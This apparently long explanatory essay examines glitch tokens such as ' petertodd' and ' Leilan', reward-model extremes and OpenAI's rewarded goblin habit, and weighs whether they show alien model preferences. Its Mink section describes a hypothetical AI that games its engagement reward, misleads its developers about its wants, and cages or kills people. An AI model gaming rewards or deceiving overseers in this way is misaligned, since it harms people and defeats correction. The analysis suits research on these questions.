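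Models often succeed in writing anomalous tokens. The user who got the remark about questions also told davinci-instruct-beta to ask " petertodd" what " petertodd" contemplates. The model repeated " petertodd" until it reached its length limit. A model that wanted to avoid this string would be unlikely to do that. GPT2-xl also copied about half of the anomalous tokens after seeing three examples. Examples can sometimes get a tuned model to do something it normally refuses, but GPT2-xl had no training in refusing requests.

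Another test for avoidance is to give the model the same characters as different tokens. If a model objected to a name or to the person it refers to, it should still object when the name is split differently. After February 2023, ChatGPT probably received " petertodd" as " pet", "erto" and "dd", according to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), a post by Watkins. It wrote cheerful verse in praise of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer. OpenAI seems to have changed the model at the same time, so the new tokens may not be the only cause of the difference. Tang and colleagues' repair is better evidence, because it fixed most repetition failures by changing only the tokens.

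GPT-4's trouble with " davidjl", which Willison noted, also looks more like misreading than avoidance. When users asked ChatGPT about the token, it misread it one way in the conversation and another way in the title it automatically generated. A model that was hiding the name from the user would have no obvious reason to hide it differently in the title.

It is also unclear what a model would gain by avoiding these strings, which have little in common apart from being rare in the training text.

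None of these tests made a model give up anything to avoid a token. OpenAI did reward its tuned models for following instructions, but these strings were probably so rare in the tuning data that failing to repeat them barely reduced the reward. A future test would need a token that the model can write, because a model that can't write a token will fail whatever the reward. The researcher could then offer points for writing the token and see whether the model still avoids it.

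### The dark themes around " petertodd"

This explanation is harder to apply to a token that keeps producing the same kind of story, as Watkins found " petertodd" did. This token produced the hyphenated output that read "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" The same prompt produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token, so he concentrated on this one.

He tested three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and the more heavily tuned text-davinci-003. For most prompts, he collected 250 completions at a temperature of 0.7. He stresses that he is writing about the token and doesn't mean to defame anyone called Peter Todd.

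Most of davinci-instruct-beta's poems about the token were bleak, with tyrants, rotting bodies and the end of the world. Far fewer were warm or hopeful, and others were about cryptocurrency. Watkins published 400 of the poems, unselected. He also had the model continue "This is the tale of petertodd and", and in almost 20% of 250 stories someone wanted to rule or destroy the world or the universe.

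In another test, he asked which character from a book, film or tradition was most closely related to " petertodd".

| Setting | Most frequent answers from davinci-instruct-beta, out of 250 | Most typical answer from text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan (75), Judas Iscariot (22) | Melchizedek |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89), Albus Dumbledore (25) | Severus Snape |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious (93), Jar Jar Binks (40) | C-3PO |
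| Shakespeare | Iago (78), Macbeth (20) | Prospero |
| Tarot cards | the Tower (142), the Devil (35) | the Hermit |

Davinci-instruct-beta named villains too often for it to be chance, but fame probably affected the answers too. For Hindu deities, the top three were Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, who are among the best known. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* doesn't report how often the model named Satan or Voldemort when asked about an ordinary name, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the token.

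Text-davinci-003 mostly answered with learned or solitary characters instead. At temperature 0, it also called " petertodd" the archetype of the hero, while the other two models called it the anti-hero. Watkins suggests that OpenAI caused the reversal by training the model to be friendly. The disagreement shows that the dark theme wasn't a fixed feature of GPT-3, but davinci-instruct-beta could still have had a preference that the other models didn't share.

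The base model's output wasn't consistent either. Many of its stories were about conquest and destruction, but at temperature 0 it generated one in which " petertodd" was saving the world.

Watkins's best evidence comes from three prompts that he also ran with two other names. One was "petertogg", an invented name that differs by two letters. The other was " gmaxwell", a glitch token that is also a Bitcoin developer's username. The table shows how often text-davinci-003 mentioned artificial intelligence.

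| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed it to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it. | about 15% | 0% | 0% |

With the second prompt, almost a quarter of the completions about " petertodd" mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, and none of the others did. These differences are far too large to be chance, and they can't come from the wording of the prompts alone or from anything shared by all glitch tokens or all Bitcoin developers. Text-davinci-003 had therefore learned to associate this token in particular with powerful AI.

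### The benign themes around " Leilan"

When Watkins prompted text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", the output usually named a different subject. In 2,000 runs, 52% of the poems mentioned " Leilan", 24% " Skydragon" and 24% " Pyrrha". Only 12 poems, or 0.6%, mentioned " petertodd".

Just before OpenAI retired the model, Watkins ran 4,608 variants of the request and recorded the five most likely names after "about". " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each had an average probability of about 22%, and " Pyrrha" had 11%, while " petertodd" came fifth. The replacement also depended on the request, and the model seems to have produced whichever name suited it. A psalm was typically about " Leilan", and a warning connected with plans for world domination was about Ultron.

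Watkins then studied " Leilan" itself. He had each model complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times and counted the words that appeared.

| Completions that mention | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| war | 15% | 6% | 26% |

The stories about the two tokens differed in tone as well. When Watkins asked the base model for a story about " petertodd" and a duck, the duck might end up tortured for eternity. In stories about " Leilan", a young girl was more likely to nurse a wounded animal back to health. When he put both names in one prompt, the model often made them opposing gods of darkness and light.

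No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan. In Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan is a fire dragon who, according to a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, represents the red bird of the Chinese constellations. The motherhood theme probably doesn't come from the game. Watkins suggests a better source, an ancient Mesopotamian city now called Tell Leilan. Archaeologists writing about the city would often have mentioned goddesses such as Ishtar.

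In a later post, *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, Watkins tried both tokens on GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl and GPT-J. He collected 250 completions of each of three prompts from each model, and had three chatbots summarise the results. The chatbots described " Leilan" mostly as a goddess, mother or wise leader, much as in GPT-3. " petertodd" was milder than in GPT-3, usually a male ruler or a technical expert and only sometimes a villain. When Watkins asked the models for lists of associated words, more of the dark associations came back.

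This is weak evidence that the two tokens have a fixed meaning. Two of the prompts called a token an "archetype", and the third asked what the two archetypes represented "respectively", which invites a contrast. The chatbots also disagreed. For GPT-2-small, one summary associated " petertodd" with authority and " Leilan" with a supporting role, while another described " Leilan" as the traditional authority. A third described the data as mainly about " Leilan" and included a guess about what " petertodd" might stand for. A better test would include ordinary names and count themes chosen in advance.

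### Rival explanations

One explanation is that the models learned a little about these tokens from their few appearances in the training data. A few files in OpenWebText contain " petertodd", so it was probably in GPT-3's training data. When a commenter searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 write " petertodd" next, many of the continuations read like a chat between Bitcoin developers.

If a token appears only a few times in the training data, a handful of hostile pages could strongly affect what a model associates with it. A commenter who said he was the developer behind " gmaxwell" wrote that he and Peter Todd had both suffered a lot of harassment and defamation on Reddit. If this caused the dark themes, " gmaxwell" should produce dark poems too. Watkins's published comparison of the two tokens covers mentions of AI but not tone, so it doesn't test this.

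A model could also associate a token with the parts of its name. Watkins and a colleague predicted a token's first letter from its GPT-J embedding with more than 97% accuracy, so embeddings contain some information about spelling. Peter and Todd are men's names, and Leilan resembles the women's names Leila and Leilani. This could explain why GPT-2 made petertodd a king and Leilan a goddess. It doesn't explain petertodd's link with AI, because the almost identical name "petertogg" rarely produced that link.

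The vector for " petertodd" might also have ended up near some unrelated words by accident. When Watkins casually asked davinci-instruct-beta what the deal was with " petertodd", it often answered as if he had asked about words such as "antagonist", "antithesis", "antitrust" and "antidote". Nothing is sinister about an antidote, and what these words most obviously share is their first three letters. The token may therefore have landed near words with a certain spelling, one of which happened to be "antagonist". (Other common substitutes, such as "tyrant", don't fit this pattern, so it is only a guess.)

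Once a prompt suggests a villain, a model can fill in the character from the stories it was trained on. In one completion, " petertodd" can't be bargained with and feels no pity, remorse or fear, which is a famous description of the robot in *The Terminator*. Commenters noticed that other completions were jokes about the actor Chuck Norris with the name changed.

Watkins's prompts sometimes encouraged the dark themes. In one case, he added to the prompt two striking lines that the base model had written, one of them about making " petertodd" do something it doesn't want to do. When he ran it again, the results were some of the most malevolent in the post. Another prompt introduced " petertodd" as an arrogant being that had surfaced inside a language model. Watkins says the resulting talk of world domination was "not that surprising".

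He also chose " petertodd" because it was the most dramatic token he had found. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 133 truly weird tokens had a 2% chance of ending up with a sinister association by accident. The chance of at least one such token would then be

1 − 0.98¹³³ ≈ 0.93.

Finding one sinister token in a search like this is therefore not surprising. But selection can't explain why the token kept producing similar themes in hundreds of new completions, or why those completions differed so much from the ones for "petertogg" and " gmaxwell".

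A token's vector stays the same in every prompt, so even a random vector can push the model towards the same themes each time. Some readers therefore also oversimplified when they dismissed the outputs as random garbage. Consistency is the first test of a preference, but it is weak evidence here because an accidental association would pass that test too.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train several copies of an open model on the same text, each with different random starting values.

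- If a token has the same theme in every copy, the theme probably comes from the training text or the name. Removing the few pages that contain the token would show which.
- If the theme changes from copy to copy, it is an accident of where the vector ended up.
- If ordinary names and random vectors produce just as many demons in the same prompts, the prompts are responsible.
- If raters who don't know which token produced which text find nothing unusual about the chosen one, the experimenter's selection is responsible.

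Several explanations could be true at once. For " Leilan", the best-supported explanation is that GPT-3 learned a little about the token from sparse training. In GPT-J, after Watkins set aside the glitch tokens that are close to everything, the nearest neighbour of " Leilan" was " Metatron", the name of a character who fights alongside Leilan in fan fiction. For " petertodd", the nearest neighbours in GPT-J were innocuous, and the source of the dark themes in GPT-3 is still unknown.

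All of these explanations concern what a token makes a model write about, not what the model prefers. Watkins compares the two tokens to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its output. A vector made from the word "wedding" can make a model bring up weddings in unrelated text, but this doesn't show that the model has a preference for weddings. To show a preference, the token would have to change the model's choices. For example, a model might choose a harmful option in a task where " petertodd" is just the name of a file, and keep choosing it even when it loses points for doing so.

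### How much a glitch should change our minds

Bayes's theorem gives a way to measure how strongly a glitch supports the idea that a model has alien wants. We start with the odds that the wants are alien rather than human-like and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if alien) / P(evidence if human-like).

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a model's wants are alien and a 70% chance that they are human-like, so the odds of alien wants are 3 to 7. The table compares two pieces of evidence using invented numbers.

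| Evidence | Chance if alien | Chance if human-like | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the wants are alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails to repeat an untrained token | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 30.5% |
| The model gives up points to avoid a token it can write | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |

The first ratio is close to 1 because an untrained vector prevents the model from reading or writing the token, whatever the model's preferences may be, so the failure barely changes the odds. The second result would be much rarer but much more informative.

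Finding more glitch tokens doesn't help much either, because the failures have a common cause. Once you know that a model has untrained tokens, you expect it to fail on most of them, so you learn almost nothing from the hundredth failure. If you treated 100 failures as independent, you would multiply the odds by 1.02 a hundred times and wrongly end up about 80% sure that the model's wants were alien.

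The dark themes have a similar problem as evidence of a preference. Satan, Voldemort and Ultron are human ideas of evil, and a model learns about them from human writing whether its own preferences are human-like or alien.

Someone who thinks glitch tokens reveal alien wants would dispute the 88%. They could argue that the kind of failure matters, because a model with human-like wants would tell the user it couldn't read the string instead of writing "You're a jerk". If a model with alien wants still gives a bad reply 90% of the time, but one with human-like wants does so only 45% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. A bad reply then raises the chance that the wants are alien from 30% to 46%.

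This argument assumes that the model can tell when it has failed to read something. ChatGPT sometimes could, since it asked for more context when a string seemed to be missing. But when it read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a word like "distribute", it may have had no sign that anything was wrong. If so, even a model with human-like wants would have given the same answer.

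## What optimised inputs and rewarded habits add on preferences

Glitch tokens provide little direct evidence of what a model wants, but there is an indirect argument that such oddities matter. Training gives a model internal representations, patterns of activity that stand for things such as a goldfish or a good answer. Each representation responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, and the input that produces the strongest response may look nothing like the training data. If so, a system that tried to maximise that response would seek out these odd inputs.

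### Inputs optimised for a single result

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the glitch tokens while developing a method that their first post also describes. The researcher chooses a word, and a program searches for the prompt that makes the model most likely to write that word next.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. A program starts with a random picture and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score for "goldfish". It adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the score, then repeats the process many times. The final picture has scales and fins, but it isn't a picture of one goldfish and doesn't resemble the training photographs. This makes it useful for checking what the classifier has learned. If the picture showed only water, the classifier would probably be recognising goldfish by their surroundings.

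A toy goldfish detector shows why the highest-scoring input looks strange. Suppose the detector gives one point for each per cent of the picture that is orange and ten points for each fin. A photograph that is 20% orange and shows five fins gets 70 points. An entirely orange picture with 40 fins gets 500, although no goldfish looks like that. The detector works well on photographs, but its score keeps rising as orange and fins are added far beyond what a photograph could show.

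Text is harder to optimise than an image because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly more orange. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjust the embeddings, which can change gradually. Most possible embeddings don't belong to any token, so the program also has to keep the adjusted embeddings close to those of real tokens. Nothing in the calculation favours readable text, and the resulting prompts don't look like sentences a person would write, but they still reflect what the model learned. For the target " girl", the program found words that led Rumbelow and Watkins to joke about the state of the internet.

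An optimised prompt produces a strong response because of associations the model learned in training, while a glitch token causes odd output because the model learned little or nothing about it. Optimised prompts are only slightly more relevant to preferences, since they show what makes a model write a certain word, and the researcher's program searches for them rather than the model.

### The argument from Mink

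In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that does its own searching. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users engaged in conversation, and Mink later becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander's review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, summarises four versions of the story.

In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a toy example with no complications, Mink keeps people in cages and forces them to chat and express delight all day. With "one minor complication", Mink prefers artificial chat partners to real ones, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has designed for the purpose. With "one modest complication", certain strange inputs activate its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation does, so Mink has other AIs send it strings like "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" forever. With "one big complication", Mink prefers angry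 partners to happy ones, for reasons nobody could have predicted.

The story rests on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but it did so by giving them many separate drives, such as hunger, lust and a desire for status. People now often satisfy these drives in ways unrelated to having children. Opioids are the closest parallel to Mink's strange strings, because they activate the brain's reward system more strongly than the experiences it evolved to respond to.

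The story also explains why good behaviour in training wouldn't reveal the problem. Mink would tell its developers that it wanted good conversations with people, because such answers keep the company happy. It might even believe what it said, just as someone who had never heard of opioids could honestly say she wanted only ordinary things.

The string in the story is probably a joke about the famous token. With those capital letters, it wouldn't be the single token that caused the trouble. More importantly, a glitch token shows only that a model can respond unpredictably to an input that training didn't prepare it for. The Mink argument requires the response to be exceptionally strong and the system to care about it.

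A system might not care about optimised inputs. Many people know that heroin would activate their reward system more than friendship does, and they still prefer friendship. They want something in the world, and their brain activity is only part of how they recognise it. Mink might likewise want conversations and regard the strange strings as a fault in its detector. But some people do become addicted, so we can't assume that every learned goal would resist such inputs.

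The preference for angry partners needs a separate argument because it has nothing to do with extreme inputs. The review gives no mechanism for it beyond the general unpredictability of evolution. Mink is a thought experiment, so it can show how a preference might go wrong but not how likely that is.

### What reward models score most highly

Researchers can look for strange extremes in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during tuning. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

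The table shows some of the results for three reward models from the same developer.

| Built on | Among the 20 highest scores | Among the 20 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder" | "murderers", "Hitler" |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | "freedom", "LOVE", ".life", "Opportunity" | ".assertFalse", ".startswith", "homosexuals" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | "LOVE", "subjective", ".Nullable", "InterruptedException" | "murderers", "Hitler" |

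Most of the top answers are sensible, but some are odd. One is "sonder", an obscure word for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It also scored well as the *worst* thing ever, so its high score can't simply mean that the reward model rates it as good. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the marker for the end of a text came second, and three fragments of code were in the top twenty. People comparing chatbot replies had presumably never seen ".Nullable" offered as the greatest thing ever, so their ratings wouldn't have trained the model to score it low.

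None of this shows that untrained tokens get extreme scores. Christian and colleagues did not test which tokens were under-trained, but Land and Bartolo had confirmed more than 3,000 in the earlier Gemma 2B. If such tokens often scored very highly by accident, some should appear among the top tokens for the four Gemma-based reward models. But each model's twenty highest-scoring tokens are nearly all ordinary words such as "love", "joy" and "connection", and none is one of Gemma's reserved placeholders.

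Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The pattern held in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After Christian and colleagues took each word's emotional tone into account, the pattern held in two models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. They suggest that the reward models inherited a bias towards common words from the language models they were built on.

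Some of the worst distortions involve familiar words. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with rankings from a website where more than 12,000 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and ideas. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users don't represent the general public, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups often appeared in the unsafe replies that raters rejected, so the reward models learned to give the terms themselves low scores. Such a bias could do real harm, and it is of a familiar human kind.

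Answers of several tokens produced stranger results. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used a program that starts from filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. With the Gemma-based model in the table's first row, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, but "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side scored 9.05. (Many chat programs use double asterisks for bold type.) Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the chance that people would prefer one reply to the other:

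P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

By this formula, people would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe. Without the one-word requirement, the search found an answer that scored 9.68 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Christian and colleagues compare such answers to pictures optimised for image classifiers.

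These results support a mild version of the Mink argument. The highest-scoring text isn't what people would like best, and some of it is nonsense. But it is still recognisably about love, life and good cheer, just as the picture crowded with fins is still recognisably about goldfish. The search can miss text that scores higher, and that text may be stranger.

### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also create an odd habit in a deployed chatbot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before, so the increase may have been small in absolute terms.

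The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions alone could have caused much of this difference, so OpenAI also examined the training. For the same task, it compared how each reward had scored replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures in particular.

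During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy style, so the habit seems to have spread from there. It could then reinforce itself, because OpenAI used some of the model's own replies as examples in later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

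The account comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders can't check the training data, but it is much better evidence of a learned disposition than a failure to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Training had shaped the model's use of "goblin" in many contexts, and the model could read and write the word normally. Several versions of the model brought up goblins unprompted across many subjects, whereas a glitch token causes trouble only when someone puts it in the prompt.

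A model can be disposed to use a word without having a preference for using it. People who keep saying "literally" have a stable habit, but few of them want the word to be used more. OpenAI measured how often the models mentioned goblins, which bears on whether the habit is stable across wordings. It didn't test whether a model would find another way to mention goblins if someone blocked the usual one, or whether it would give anything up to mention them.

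OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of the creatures. Even if the instruction worked perfectly, this wouldn't show that the model had no preference, since a person can stop telling a favourite joke when an employer asks. If the model chose tasks about goblins even when other tasks were worth more points, that would suggest more than a verbal habit.

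### Whether models reach the extremes

Mink has a standard for what it likes and searches for whatever meets that standard best. Today's AI systems mostly separate the two. A reward model scores replies but doesn't act to get high scores. A chatbot acts, but it normally draws one likely token after another without searching for the reply a reward model would score highest.

The search happens mainly in training, and developers usually limit it. They penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result of such training:

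new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply with a high reward can therefore stay rare if the original model almost never wrote it.

For example, suppose the original model gives a sensible reply 20% of the time and a nonsensical one once in a billion replies. The reward model scores the sensible reply 4 and the nonsensical one 10.

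| β | How often the trained model gives the nonsensical reply, compared with the sensible one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 times as often |
| 3 | 0.33 times as often |
| 4 | 130 times as often |

The nonsense is irrelevant when the reward applies weak pressure, but it becomes the usual reply when the pressure is somewhat stronger. A developer who sees good behaviour at one setting therefore can't assume that a higher setting will be as safe.

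The formula describes the ideal result, which real training may never reach. In this kind of training, a model learns from the replies it writes. If it wrote ten million, the chance that any of them was the once-in-a-billion reply would be about 1%. But the model already used the word "goblin" sometimes, so the reward had something to reinforce. Ordinary training is therefore more likely to exaggerate an existing habit than to introduce a bizarre string.

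Small changes could still add up to a large one, because each round of training makes some unusual replies more common, and this makes stranger ones more likely to appear. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which too much training against a reward model made the outputs degenerate. They also say it is unclear how the quirks they found interact with the penalty during training.

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if a reward had turned one into the other. They first scored each token by log(q/p), where p and q are its probabilities under the first and second models. This measure can give extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever write. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores 6.9, while a word that goes from 5% to 50% scores only 2.3.

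They therefore multiplied each score by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token's score falls to about 0.000000003, and the word's becomes 0.63. When they applied the weighted measure to a Gemma and a Llama model, "Freedom" was at one end of the ranking, and the asterisks for bold type were at the other, followed by "Love". The weighting removes the junk because it counts only differences that would show up in what the models write. A system that searched for the highest score, however unlikely the text, would not be protected from junk in this way.

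Such a system is possible. The program that found "Keep it imperfections beautiful" needed only access to the scores and a way to swap tokens, though it was not a chatbot. An AI agent that could repeatedly try out replies on its own scoring program would be more like Mink, but it would still be raising the score because someone had told it to.

### Whether further training removes the oddities

More training can weaken an unwanted tendency without removing it. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models built on Llama favoured words such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words such as "love". In a follow-up, they built new reward models on both families and trained them with the same human preference data and settings. The gap between the two shrank early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Other runs suggested that overcoming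 the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the developer used a method that preserves more of the original language model. These figures all concern ordinary words that appear often in the data. A strange string that appears in none of the comparisons gets no direct correction, however many there are.

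The goblins were also hard to get rid of. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned them less. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. A rewarded habit can therefore outlast the setting that produced it, but GPT-5.5 isn't evidence that the habit resists correction, because it hadn't had the full correction.

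Developers could also deliberately search for nonsense that a reward model scores highly, have people rate it, and add those ratings to the training data. If each new search found text closer to what people like, the high-scoring nonsense would be a temporary fault. If the searches kept finding new nonsense with equally high scores, the worry behind Mink would be harder to dismiss. Researchers would still have to show that a language model trained with those scores would choose the nonsense over an ordinary conversation.
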